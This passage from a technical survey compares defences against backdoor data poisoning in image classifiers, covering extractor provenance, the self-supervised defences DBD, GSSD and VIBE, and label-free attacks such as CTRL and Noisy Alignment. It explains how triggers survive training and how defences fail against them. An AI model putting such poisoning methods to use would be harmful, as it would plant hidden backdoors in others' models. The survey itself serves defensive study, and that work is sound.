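An extractor trained with labels can still be clean, as long as it never saw the suspect dataset's labels. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet meets this condition as fully as DINOv2 does. So does DeiT3, a vision transformer that *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses as its example of supervised training.

These networks have much better-documented data. Academic researchers assembled ImageNet, people labelled it by hand, and anyone can obtain it for research. It dates from 2009, eight years before *BadNets*. Nobody has shown that it contains no triggers, but an attacker would have had to plant them years before researchers described the attack. Trigger-free pretraining is therefore more plausible for ImageNet than for any dataset collected from the web since. This argument applies only to the original files, because someone may have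 altered later copies.

A model trained on labelled images may still have learned from data that is not public. Siméoni and colleagues point out that early vision transformers owed much of their success to JFT, a proprietary Google dataset of 300 million labelled images. A defender has to read the description of the specific weights, since the same architecture may be available in versions trained on very different data.

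Defences use this type of extractor less often. Zhu and colleagues, whose plots of patched images appear in the previous section, used an ImageNet ResNet-18 to study where triggers end up in feature space, not to clean a dataset.

### A network that the defender trains

A defender can avoid most questions about provenance by training an extractor on a separate, curated dataset. Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and used it to examine CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained their own network mainly so that they could optimise it for cosine similarity, which their defence uses to compare images. Pretrained models are typically optimised for a linear classifier.

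The choice also gives good provenance. The defender knows that no images or labels from the suspect dataset reached the network, and that the weights are authentic because nobody else handled them. The defender relies on the people who assembled CIFAR-100 only for the absence of triggers in the pretraining data, and that dataset is as old as ImageNet. Its 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels are few and small enough to search thoroughly for known triggers, but they provide much less to learn from than ImageNet.

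### Whether pooled features weaken a small trigger

Defenders who use a CNN usually take its pooled features, and one can argue simply that averaging makes a small trigger harmless. For a 224 × 224 image, ResNet-18's final feature map has 7 × 7 cells, so pooling averages each feature over 49 cells. If a trigger changes a feature by δ in only one cell, the average changes by δ/49, or about 2% of δ.

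Suppose a feature has the value 1 everywhere and the white square raises it to 6 in the corner cell. The pooled value rises from 1 to 1.10. If a deer occupies 24 cells and raises another feature by the same amount in each, that feature's pooled value rises from 1 to 3.45, so the deer has 24 times as much influence as the trigger.

This advantage depends on the size of the final feature map. Versions of ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10 have a final map of 4 × 4 cells, so a change in one cell moves the average by a sixteenth of that change. The standard ImageNet version reduces a 32 × 32 image to a single cell, so pooling does not dilute the trigger unless the defender enlarges the image first.

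The argument also assumes that the trigger affects only one cell. A cell's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it, and in ResNet-18's final map it is 435 × 435 pixels, which is larger than the image. The white square can therefore change all 49 cells. If it raised the feature by 5 in every cell, the pooled value would also rise by 5. Cells usually respond most strongly to pixels near the centre of their receptive field, so the real effect probably lies between a change in one cell and an equal change in all 49. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information in every layer, so there is even less reason to expect the change to stay in one place.

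Large activations can also undo the dilution. A typical CNN doesn't limit how far one cell can change, and a change of 245 in a single cell moves the average by 5. *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes earlier work that found a few patches with unusually large vectors in DINOv2 and other vision transformers. These patches occur in parts of the image with little detail, where the network apparently stores information about the whole picture. Their vectors have more weight in an average over patches. Later models include register tokens, extra positions that can hold this information instead. Siméoni and colleagues report that registers kept the size of DINOv3's patch vectors stable, although other kinds of outliers appeared during longer training.

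Many applications of transformers use the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, instead of averaging patches. Oquab and colleagues tried linear classifiers on the class token alone and on the class token combined with averaged patches, and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy.

Even if pooling dilutes the trigger, a head can reverse much of the dilution by giving the remaining trace a larger weight. Pooling also does not stop an extractor trained on poisoned data from amplifying the trigger. The poisoned ResNets in earlier sections pool their features too, and their attack success rates were often above 90%.

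The nearest evidence on frozen features comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 extractor, an architecture that normally ends in average pooling. In their undefended runs on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the small patch succeeded more often than the Blended pattern, which covers the whole image. Averaging should not dilute a pattern that large, so one would expect the patch to do worse if pooling gave useful protection against small patches. However, the two triggers differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the same extractor without pooling. The effect of pooling has therefore not been measured separately, and a defender has no experimental basis for relying on it for protection.

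If pooling did hide the trigger, it would also make clean-label poison harder to detect. Han and colleagues argue that such poison differs from ordinary images only in small details, so a defence has to use features that retain them. Features that lose the trigger suit a label audit, which checks whether an image labelled "truck" lies among other truck images, but they are poorly suited to finding the trigger itself.

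### Strong features or known data

The extractors with the best features tend to be trained on the data that is hardest to inspect. A defender who chooses an extractor trained on known data may therefore lose some performance, and the size of the loss depends on the task.

As a baseline with no backdoor defence, Sabolić and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on poisoned labels, using features from the largest DINOv2 model. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet-1k.

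| Suspect dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Range across attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 6.7% | 0.2% to 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 57.7% | 45.6% to 66.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 78.8% | 3.7% | 0.1% to 9.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch attack succeeded on only 5.2% of images, even though the attacker poisoned a tenth of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues poisoned far fewer images, yet the same kind of attack succeeded on about 92%. Their weaker extractor was trained on STL-10, a public set of roughly 100,000 mostly unlabelled photographs. The two studies also used different architectures and heads, so feature quality may explain only part of the difference.

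Strong features are not reliable protection. On CIFAR-100, the patch attack succeeded on 66.6% of images with the same DINOv2 model. The ratio of poisoned to genuine images in the target class does not seem to explain the high success rate. The ratio is ten to one on CIFAR-100 (5,000 to 500), but at the same poisoning rate it is about a hundred to one on ImageNet-1k, where the patch succeeded on only 4.0% of images.

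In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a more controlled comparison. They saved a ResNet-18 at several stages of training on clean CIFAR-10 images, and also trained LeNet, a much smaller CNN. They froze each version and trained linear classifiers on its features to tell trucks from ships, with poisoned examples in the data. Better extractors placed the two classes farther apart relative to the spread within each class, and poisoning then increased the error less, with a correlation of −0.98 between separation and error increase. The result was similar when the extractor's own training data contained no trucks or ships. Because the attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate rather than install a trigger, the results support the general idea that well-separated classes are harder to poison, but do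 not establish it for backdoors.

Other defences can work with a weak extractor. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* replaced its usual model with a version of CLIP that classified only 7.5% of images correctly. The attack success rate after the defence was still only 0.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. This method also uses the losses of a model trained on the suspect dataset, and CLIP only has to help rank examples by how suspicious they look. A defence that relies on the extractor alone would probably need a much stronger one.

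Training only on known data may also reduce accuracy less than is commonly assumed. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained a large DINOv2 model, with about 300 million parameters, on ImageNet-22k alone. The largest released DINOv2 model was trained on all 142 million images, and *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports its scores. The table compares the two models' accuracy on ImageNet-1k with frozen features.

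| Model | Training images | Nearest neighbours | Linear head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large DINOv2, retrained | 14 million, public | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Largest released DINOv2 | 142 million, mostly unreleased | 83.5% | 86.5% |

The gap is only 1.4 points for nearest neighbours and 2.5 for a linear head, and some of it must come from the difference in model size. Franca's own architecture, trained on the same public images, did slightly better than the retrained DINOv2, scoring 82.2% with nearest neighbours and 84.5% with a linear head.

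With only about a million training images, a defender gains little from a bigger network. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) reports experiments with DINOv2 models trained only on ImageNet-1k, a dataset of about that size. The largest model's nearest-neighbour accuracy levelled off where that of the smaller ones did. On a test of matching corresponding points between images, it scored 47.2% after three times as much training, compared with 47.3% for a smaller model.

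Models trained on ImageNet also have an advantage when tested on it, and models with similar ImageNet scores can differ widely on other subjects. When Siméoni and colleagues switched from raw Instagram images to their final training mixture, accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet-1k, but from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Outsiders cannot inspect the data used for either version, but the comparison shows that the choice of training images can matter much more for subjects other than everyday objects.

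Medical images are even farther from the pretraining data. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* reasons that DINOv2's training set probably contains few or no medical scans, because Meta selected crawled images for their similarity to ordinary photographs. This helps meet the condition that the images be unseen in pretraining, but the features may not separate healthy scans from diseased ones. In a plot of the features, the same body parts had matching colours across scans. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because scans of the same body part look alike.

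Training on the specialised domain does not always help. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that DINOv3 trained on ordinary images outperformed established satellite-image models on a standard benchmark, despite using only the three visible colour channels. On the same benchmark, it also outperformed a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images. These comparisons cover classification and image segmentation, and may not carry over to finding poisoned labels.

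A simple way to check whether an extractor suits the domain is to compute how often an image's nearest neighbours share its label in the suspect dataset. With good features and at most a tenth of the labels wrong, most images should have the same label as their neighbours. Low agreement suggests that the extractor does not suit the domain, in which case an audit based on that extractor would flag many clean scans. A hospital might then prefer a network trained on its own verified scans, if it has enough of them.

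For ordinary photographs, a strong public model from a maker with no connection to the dataset's supplier seems the better choice for a label audit. An unrelated backdoor in the extractor would disturb the audit only if the suspect images happened to contain its trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe a dishonest provider who supplies both the extractor and the dataset and puts the same trigger in each. The case for a model trained on known data is stronger if the defender plans to build the final classifier on the extractor, because the classifier would then include any backdoor in the extractor. Franca, or DINOv2 retrained on ImageNet-22k, would be a reasonable compromise.

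### The candidates compared

In the table, "check dates" means the condition holds if the suspect images were not online when the maker collected the training data. "Check file" means the defender has to compare the download with the maker's release. All these models meet the condition of unseen labels as long as they stay frozen.

| Extractor | Training data and who assembled it | Open to inspection | Unseen images | Trigger-free pretraining | Authentic weights | Use in defence papers |
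| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, 88% from a web crawl (Meta) | Recipe only | Check dates | Unverifiable | Check file | Dey and Islam; Sabolić and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million Instagram images, plus similar images and public datasets (Meta) | Recipe only | Check dates | Unverifiable | Check file | – |
| Franca | ImageNet-22k and 600 million LAION-COCO images (academic researchers, LAION) | Yes | Search the data | Testable for known triggers | Check file | – |
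| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs (OpenAI) | No | Check dates | Unverifiable | Check file | *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense*; Chen and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP | Web image-text pairs filtered with CLIP (LAION) | Yes, through links | Search the data | Testable for known triggers | Check file | – |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI image-text pairs (Google) | No | Check dates | Unverifiable | Check file | – |
| ResNet-18 or DeiT3 with ImageNet labels | 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet-1k (academic researchers) | Yes | Search the data | Likely, given its age | Check file | Zhu and colleagues, for analysis only |
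| ResNet-18 trained by the defender | 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-100 (academic researchers) | Yes | Yes | Likely, given its age | Yes | Han and colleagues |

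## Self-supervised extractors trained on the suspect dataset

A defender who does not want to rely on someone else's model can discard the labels and train an extractor on the suspect images. The defender then knows where the weights came from, and no false label has influenced them. But the extractor was trained on every triggered image in the dataset, so whether it is still clean depends on whether the attack needs the labels to work.

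### What training without labels leaves out

Most of these defences use SimCLR, a self-supervised method that compares two altered views of each image. If one view has the feature vector z and the other has z⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(z · z⁺ / T) / Σ exp(z · z′ / T) ]

The sum runs over all other views in the batch, including z⁺, and the constant T sets how strongly the loss separates similar vectors. Training moves the vectors for two views of the same image closer together and the vectors for views of different images further apart. This is called contrastive learning.

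Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, use a linear classifier to show what false labels add. Let x be an unmarked truck image and Δ the change that the trigger makes to it. Suppose the classifier has learned to call x a truck and x + Δ a deer, each by a margin of at least m:

(w_truck − w_deer) · x ≥ m

(w_deer − w_truck) · (x + Δ) ≥ m

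Adding the two inequalities gives (w_deer − w_truck) · Δ ≥ 2m. The trigger must outweigh the evidence for a truck by the full margin, so it gets more weight than the truck needs. Without the false label, the second inequality no longer applies.

Huang and colleagues add that random cropping and recolouring damage the trigger during training. In their plots of CIFAR-10 features, poisoned images formed their own cluster after supervised training but lay among images of their true class after SimCLR training on the same images.

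### Decoupled training

Huang and colleagues built the defence DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence) on this observation:

1. Train an extractor with SimCLR on the suspect images without labels.
2. Freeze it, train a head on all the images with their suspect labels, and rank the images by loss.
3. Keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, remove the others, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves with semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled images.

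DBD treats a low loss as a sign of a trustworthy label, whereas anti-backdoor learning treats it as a sign of poison. DBD's self-supervised extractor still gives a truck image stamped with the trigger the features of a truck, so the label "deer" is hard to fit when the head is trained, and its loss stays high.

Huang and colleagues tested parts of the procedure separately on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the images, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. This is a clean-label attack that distorts images of the target class before adding the trigger. The table gives attack success rates, and clean accuracy from the BadNets runs.

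| Procedure | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 98.25% | 98.64% | 99.19% | 94.92% |
| DBD with a supervised extractor | 100% | 99.93% | 98.40% | 98.50% | 93.66% |
| Frozen SimCLR extractor with an ordinary head | 5.20% | 12.19% | 9.48% | 5.87% | 82.25% |
| Full DBD | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | 0.34% | 92.41% |

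The defence fails if the extractor learns from the poisoned labels, even if the later steps are the same. Freezing the extractor lowers accuracy, but later fine-tuning recovers most of the loss.

The third row is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained heads on a frozen clean extractor and found attack success rates of around 90%. Their extractor was trained on other photographs and their head had three layers, which may have made the trigger easier for the head to use. Alternatively, SimCLR's training, which cropped and recoloured the trigger many times, may have made its features insensitive to it. Neither study tested these explanations.

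DBD has since failed in other people's tests. Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks against it approached 100% as they poisoned more images with a faint pattern over the whole picture. They suggest that DBD fails because it selects images in repeated rounds, so if a few poisoned images pass as clean, the network learns the trigger from them and accepts more in the next round.

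Adap-Blend, one of the attacks by Qi and colleagues that leave some triggered images correctly labelled, requires poisoning only 1% of the dataset. Sabolić and colleagues found that the DBD defence strengthened this backdoor, raising its success rate from 64.9% to 99.9%.

### Removing poison and correcting labels

Wang and colleagues also start with SimCLR, but they clean the dataset once and then train a new classifier on it. For each image, the 2,500 nearest neighbours in feature space vote on its class. The defender rejects the image if the vote disagrees with its label. A rejected image returns to the dataset with the winning class as its new label if the vote is decisive enough. The threshold for a decisive vote comes from the accepted images, so the defender does not have to guess how many images are poisoned.

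They tested each step on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 BadNets images.

| Cleaning steps | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 94.19% |
| Rejection only | 68.9% | 91.94% |
| Relabelling only | 79.8% | 94.06% |
| Rejection and relabelling | 4.2% | 92.37% |

Rejection removed almost 97% of the poisoned images, along with 11% of the clean ones. The 32 remaining poisoned images were still enough to install a backdoor that worked more than two-thirds of the time. Relabelling counteracts them with images that contain the trigger but are labelled with their true class, so the classifier learns that the trigger does not predict the target class.

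Feature quality also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, only 22% of the clean images passed the vote and clean accuracy fell to 51.15%. The autoencoder was also trained without labels, but its features did not group images by class well enough.

### Poison near its true class and poison far from every class

Comparing an image with its neighbours in feature space works if a truck image stamped with a trigger stays close to other truck images. In *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) found that it does not always do so. They divide attacks into non-disruptive ones, which leave an image's features close to those of its original class, and disruptive ones, which move the features away from the data manifold, the region of feature space that ordinary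 images occupy.

The small BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 was non-disruptive, but a strong BadNets attack on larger ImageNet photographs, with a 32 × 32 pixel logo as the trigger, was disruptive. The category therefore depends on the trigger and dataset as well as the type of attack. The label-consistent attack was disruptive in their plots, whereas Huang and colleagues had seen its images near their true class. Both groups relied on two-dimensional plots of SimCLR features, so the disagreement may not be real.

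Their defence, GSSD (generative self-supervised defence), looks for both kinds. For each label y, it uses a small network called a normalising flow to fit a density p_y to the SimCLR features of all images with that label. The density is higher where such images are more common.

GSSD first looks for the target class. If 500 trucks, ships and other objects are labelled "deer", the density of the deer class will be unusually high for images from the rest of the dataset, which suggests non-disruptive poison. For disruptive poison, GSSD checks whether more than about 5% of a class has very low density under every other class.

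Within a suspicious class, it compares how well each image fits its label and how well it fits the best alternative:

p_deer(z) / max p_k(z), with the maximum over all classes k other than deer

A stamped truck has a low ratio because the truck density fits it well, whereas a disruptively poisoned image has a high ratio because only the deer density was fitted to similar images. GSSD keeps the least suspicious 30% of the class (15% for disruptive poison) and sets aside the most suspicious 15%. After a non-disruptive attack, it relabels the set-aside images with the best alternative class. It trains a classifier on the kept images and all the unsuspicious classes, then briefly fine-tunes it on the relabelled images.

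Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, GSSD had an average attack success rate of 0.48% and a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 15.05% and 90.2% for DBD. The final fine-tuning on relabelled images was again decisive, reducing BadNets' success rate from 95.92% to 0.14%. Even for a classifier trained on the entire poisoned dataset, fine-tuning on these images reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.48%.

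GSSD depends on finding the target class and assumes that the attacker has only one. When only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) was poisoned, GSSD did not find the target class, and BadNets succeeded on 99.06% of images, the same as without a defence. DBD, which does not need to identify a target class, reduced the rate to 2.45%.

### Clean labels as hidden variables

VIBE, the later defence from *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, avoids dividing the data into clean and poisoned parts. It treats the label y in the dataset as an observation and the true class l as a hidden (latent) variable. For an image x,

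p(y | x) = Σ_l p(l | x) × p(y | l, x)

The first factor is the classifier that the defender wants. The second describes how true classes turn into dataset labels, including any changes the attacker made. Training alternates between two steps, following the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

- E-step: keep the network fixed and estimate the true class of every training image from its content and its dataset label. These estimates are called pseudolabels.
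- M-step: keep the pseudolabels fixed and update the network by gradient descent so that it predicts them, and so that its model of the labelling process explains the dataset labels.

Suppose a stamped truck is labelled "deer", and the classifier gives it a 95% probability of being a truck and 1% of being a deer. Suppose also that the current model of the labelling process gives the label "deer" to 2% of true trucks and 98% of true deer. The weight is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for truck and 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 for deer, so truck is favoured by about two to one. If the classifier were less certain, with 90% for truck and 5% for deer, the weights would be 0.018 and 0.049, and the false label would be favoured. VIBE therefore needs an extractor that already separates the classes well.

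The E-step uses these weights to assign all images to classes at once, by solving an optimal transport problem that makes the size of each class match its estimated share of the dataset. It also sharpens the weights, so that a two-to-one preference for one class over another becomes close to certain.

Sabolić and colleagues pretrain a ResNet-18 on the suspect images without labels, then train the whole network for 30,000 gradient updates, repeating the E-step every 1,000. Before this, they group the images by similarity and delete the most remote group if it is far enough from the others. This filtering is meant to remove disruptive clean-label poison, and it lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate from 14% to 6.3%.

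The VIBE paper compares VIBE with DBD but not with GSSD, which came from the same group. The VIBE and GSSD papers describe matching attacks and poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, so their attack success rates can be compared. The VIBE column is for the version whose labelling model depends on the image.

| Attack | DBD | GSSD | VIBE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
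| WaNet | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent | 0.0% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 1.8% | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.9% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

GSSD did better than VIBE on the three attacks that VIBE handled worst. But VIBE has higher clean accuracy, about 94%, and covers cases outside GSSD's assumptions. When an attack gave every class its own target, VIBE reduced the attack's success rate from 91.5% to 1.2%. A simpler version of VIBE, whose labelling model ignores the image, also recovered the attacker's rule for changing labels. When Sabolić and colleagues combined a BadNets attack with a label-consistent one, the resulting trigger succeeded on 99.8% of images under DBD and on at most 2.0% under either version of VIBE.

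### Replacing the home-trained extractor with a public one

None of these methods requires an extractor trained on the suspect images. In the GSSD experiments, Sabolić and colleagues replaced SimCLR with a public CLIP model and obtained similar results on CIFAR-10, with attack success rates of 0.10% for BadNets, 0.88% for Blended and 0.81% for WaNet. With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, the rates were 6.00%, 76.40% and 0.42%.

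In the VIBE experiments, the largest DINOv2 model was kept frozen and only the remaining parameters were trained. For each dataset, the table gives results averaged over the attacks for the simpler version of VIBE and for DBD with the same features.

| Suspect dataset | DBD, attack success | VIBE, attack success | DBD, clean accuracy | VIBE, clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
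| CIFAR-100 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.0% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 83.0% |

A linear classifier on the same features was easy to backdoor on CIFAR-100, so the protection there comes mostly from how VIBE handles labels. Good features still help a lot. Adap-Blend succeeded on 36.7% of images when this version of VIBE used its own ResNet-18, but on only 0.6% when it used DINOv2. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because DINOv2 is also about a hundred times larger than ResNet-18.

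A public model also saves time. On CIFAR-100, self-supervised pretraining took 8.5 hours on one graphics card and the rest of VIBE took 0.9 hours. The remaining reason to train one's own extractor is to avoid relying on an outside supplier, and this reason holds only if the suspect images cannot plant a backdoor in the extractor.

### Poisoning without labels

In three published attacks on self-supervised learning, the attacker only adds or alters a small number of unlabelled images. The victim trains an extractor on the whole collection and then a classifier on top, and the classifier assigns triggered images to the attacker's class. Huang and colleagues excluded attacks on self-supervised learning from their study on the grounds that such attacks need control over the training process as well as the data, but these three do not need control over training.

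The earliest of the three attacks, by Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, uses a visible patch. Li, Pang and colleagues presented the second, CTRL, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Its trigger is a pattern too faint for people to notice. The attacker has a small set of images from the target class and does not know the network or the training method. Their main result is an attack success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the images poisoned.

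The rates in the same paper's main comparison are lower, at 61.9% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on the self-supervised method, and 20.4% to 39.2% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) later reported 98.3% for the same kind of trigger with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, so a result near the headline figure is possible under favourable conditions.

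The third attack, Noisy Alignment, comes from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker also knows nothing about the network or training method, but has some images of the target class and some unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues compared all three attacks, using about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 (0.5% of the dataset) and 2,500 on CIFAR-10. They report the CIFAR-10 rate as 0.5% too, but 2,500 of 50,000 images is 5%. The ranges cover four self-supervised methods.

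| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saha and colleagues | 40.1% to 69.2% | 33.9% to 70.2% |
| CTRL | 11.2% to 22.0% | 0.1% to 4.7% |
| Noisy Alignment | 72.6% to 85.6% | 64.8% to 97.1% |

CTRL did much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its original paper, partly because they blurred some of the training views, a common step in self-supervised learning. Without the blur, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to between 40.1% and 81.1%. Sabolić and colleagues found that CTRL worked when they stored pixel values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, but not when they rounded them to the 8-bit integers of ordinary image files. CTRL may therefore fail for an attacker who has to supply ordinary image files. Noisy Alignment and the attack by Saha and colleagues use visible patches, which rounding should hardly affect.

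Removing the labels can make the attack more successful. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network on the ImageNet-100 images poisoned with Saha and colleagues' method, the attack success rate was 24.8%, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, and the supervised network's rate was 80.9%.

### Why matching views can tie a trigger to a class

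If an image shows a deer and a trigger, one crop may contain mostly the deer and the other mostly the trigger. The extractor can lower its loss by giving both crops similar vectors, so it learns to associate the trigger with deer without using a label.

Li and colleagues make this precise with a simplified model in which the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the features of the clean image x and the trigger r:

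f(triggered x) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Let x⁺ and r⁺ denote the same content in the other view. The similarity between the two views is then

(1 − α)² f(x) · f(x⁺) + α² f(r) · f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺) ]

Training increases this sum. The first term matches the clean content with itself, the second matches the trigger with itself, and the terms in square brackets match the trigger with the clean content. With α = 0.3, the weights are 0.49 for the clean content, 0.09 for the trigger and 0.21 for each mixed term, so training puts substantial pressure on the extractor to give the trigger and the image's class similar features.

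The formula also explains why this does not happen with the 500 stamped images in the running example. They come from nine classes, which do not include the target, deer, so the mixed terms draw the trigger towards those nine classes instead. If the attacker stamped 500 deer images, every mixed term would draw the trigger towards deer.

The trigger must also survive the changes made to each view. Random crops often cut off a white square in the corner. Li and colleagues found that a patch in a fixed position had a success rate of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10, about chance level for ten classes, while a patch placed at random positions reached 33.2% to 53.1%.

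A very strong trigger fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues found that the success rate against contrastive learning first rose with the trigger's strength and then fell sharply. If the trigger dominates the image, too little of the original content remains for the extractor to associate with the trigger. In supervised training, the success rate rose and stayed near 100%, because the label links the trigger to the target class.

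### Defences when the images are the attack

Poison of this kind is difficult for the defences described above because its features mix with those of the target class. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using equal numbers of images from each class and from the poison. About 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned, and roughly as many came from the target class itself. The poisoned images also belong to the target class, so their labels are correct and neither a vote among neighbours nor GSSD's density ratio can detect them as mislabelled.

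Training loss is no more useful for finding poisoned images in contrastive training. Li and colleagues flagged the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which contained 92.8% of the poison in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. They also found that a classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones. They concluded that DBD's selection step would tend to fail, though they did not run the complete defence.

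Sabolić and colleagues did run it on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with CTRL and stored in the format that preserves the attack. They also tried MIMIC, a self-supervised pretraining method designed to resist poisoning. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Pretraining | Linear classifier | DBD | VIBE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 64.3%, 81.0% | 30.6%, 51.4% | 26.8%, 84.5% |
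| SimCLR with MIMIC | 7.7%, 61.9% | 0.0%, 49.8% | 4.2%, 71.6% |

VIBE removes more than half of the attack's effect, but the trigger still works on one image in four, which is a serious backdoor. MIMIC reduces this to one image in 24 but lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 percentage points.

Changing the views has a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, so that crops rarely separated the trigger from the object. This reduced the success rate of Noisy Alignment from 82.3% to 0.5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%. Small crops make the attack possible, but the extractor also learns from them to recognise an object from its parts.

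Searching for unusually dense groups is more promising. Li and colleagues found that CTRL-style images lie much closer to one another than images of any clean class do, even though they overlap with the target class. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a fast clustering algorithm removed 96.6% of the poison and 10.2% of the clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 13.3%. A stricter setting kept nearly all the clean images but removed only 80.1% of the poison, and the attack success rate was 43.8%. A slower algorithm found 99.6% of the poison without removing any clean images. These tests used one kind of trigger, and an attacker could try to spread the poisoned images out.

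The papers introducing DBD, GSSD and VIBE each also test the defence against an attack designed to defeat it, with a trigger optimised for its effect on self-supervised features. The attack success rates were only 1.02%, 0.27% and 0.6% respectively. Huang and colleagues, who developed DBD, suggest that a trigger optimised for one extractor loses much of its effect when the defender trains a new one. But the attacks on DBD and GSSD used false labels, so those two results give little reassurance about an attacker who adds the trigger only to images of the target class.

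### When such an extractor counts as clean

Strictly, an extractor trained on the suspect images is clean only if the images are clean, and the defender does not know whether they are. The defender can still treat the extractor as clean against an attack that depends on false labels, if the triggered images come from many classes and keep most of their original content. Standard dirty-label attacks such as BadNets, Blended and WaNet usually meet these conditions, and the defences in this section work well against them.

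A defender should not treat the extractor as clean if the attacker may have put the trigger mainly on images of the target class. Checking labels cannot rule this out, because they would all be correct. Using the extractor only to clean the dataset and then training the final classifier from scratch does not solve the problem, because the poisoned images would pass the cleaning step and become an ordinary clean-label attack on the new classifier. The supervised networks of Chen and colleagues were backdoored this way.

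How much this matters depends on where the data came from. If the defender took the photographs and a contractor labelled them, an attacker among the annotators could change labels but not pixels, and a self-supervised extractor trained on those photographs would be clean in the strict sense. If the images came from strangers, a public extractor that predates their collection is safer for examining them, as long as the defender has reason to trust its maker.

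## Auditing a dataset with a frozen extractor

If a contractor labelled photographs that the defender took, the defender can trust the images and has to check only the labels. A label audit checks them with an extractor that was not trained on those labels. The same audit can find dirty-label poison, such as the 500 stamped images labelled "deer", as long as the extractor still places a stamped truck near other trucks.

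The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the frozen extractor once, without random cropping or recolouring, and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Score each image by how badly its label fits its position in feature space.
3. Choose a deletion rule, such as a threshold on the score, and delete the images it selects.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the remaining images.
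5. Measure the new classifier's clean accuracy and, where the trigger is known, its attack success rate.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) splits detectors of ordinary labelling mistakes into a score and a threshold in the same way. The extractor is a separate choice, and Dey and Islam varied these parts one at a time.

### Two scores for one label

Neighbour disagreement is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own:

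d(i) = (number of the k neighbours of image i with a different label) / k

Dey and Islam normally use k = 20. They adapted the score from Deep k-NN, a defence that Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Deep k-NN deletes an image if its label is not the most common one among its neighbours.

The prototype margin compares the image with whole classes. The prototype μ_c of class c is the mean feature vector of all images labelled c, scaled to length 1. For an image with feature vector f and label y,

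p(i) = max_c (f · μ_c) − f · μ_y

The margin is zero if the image is closest to the prototype of its own label. Otherwise it measures how much better another class fits.

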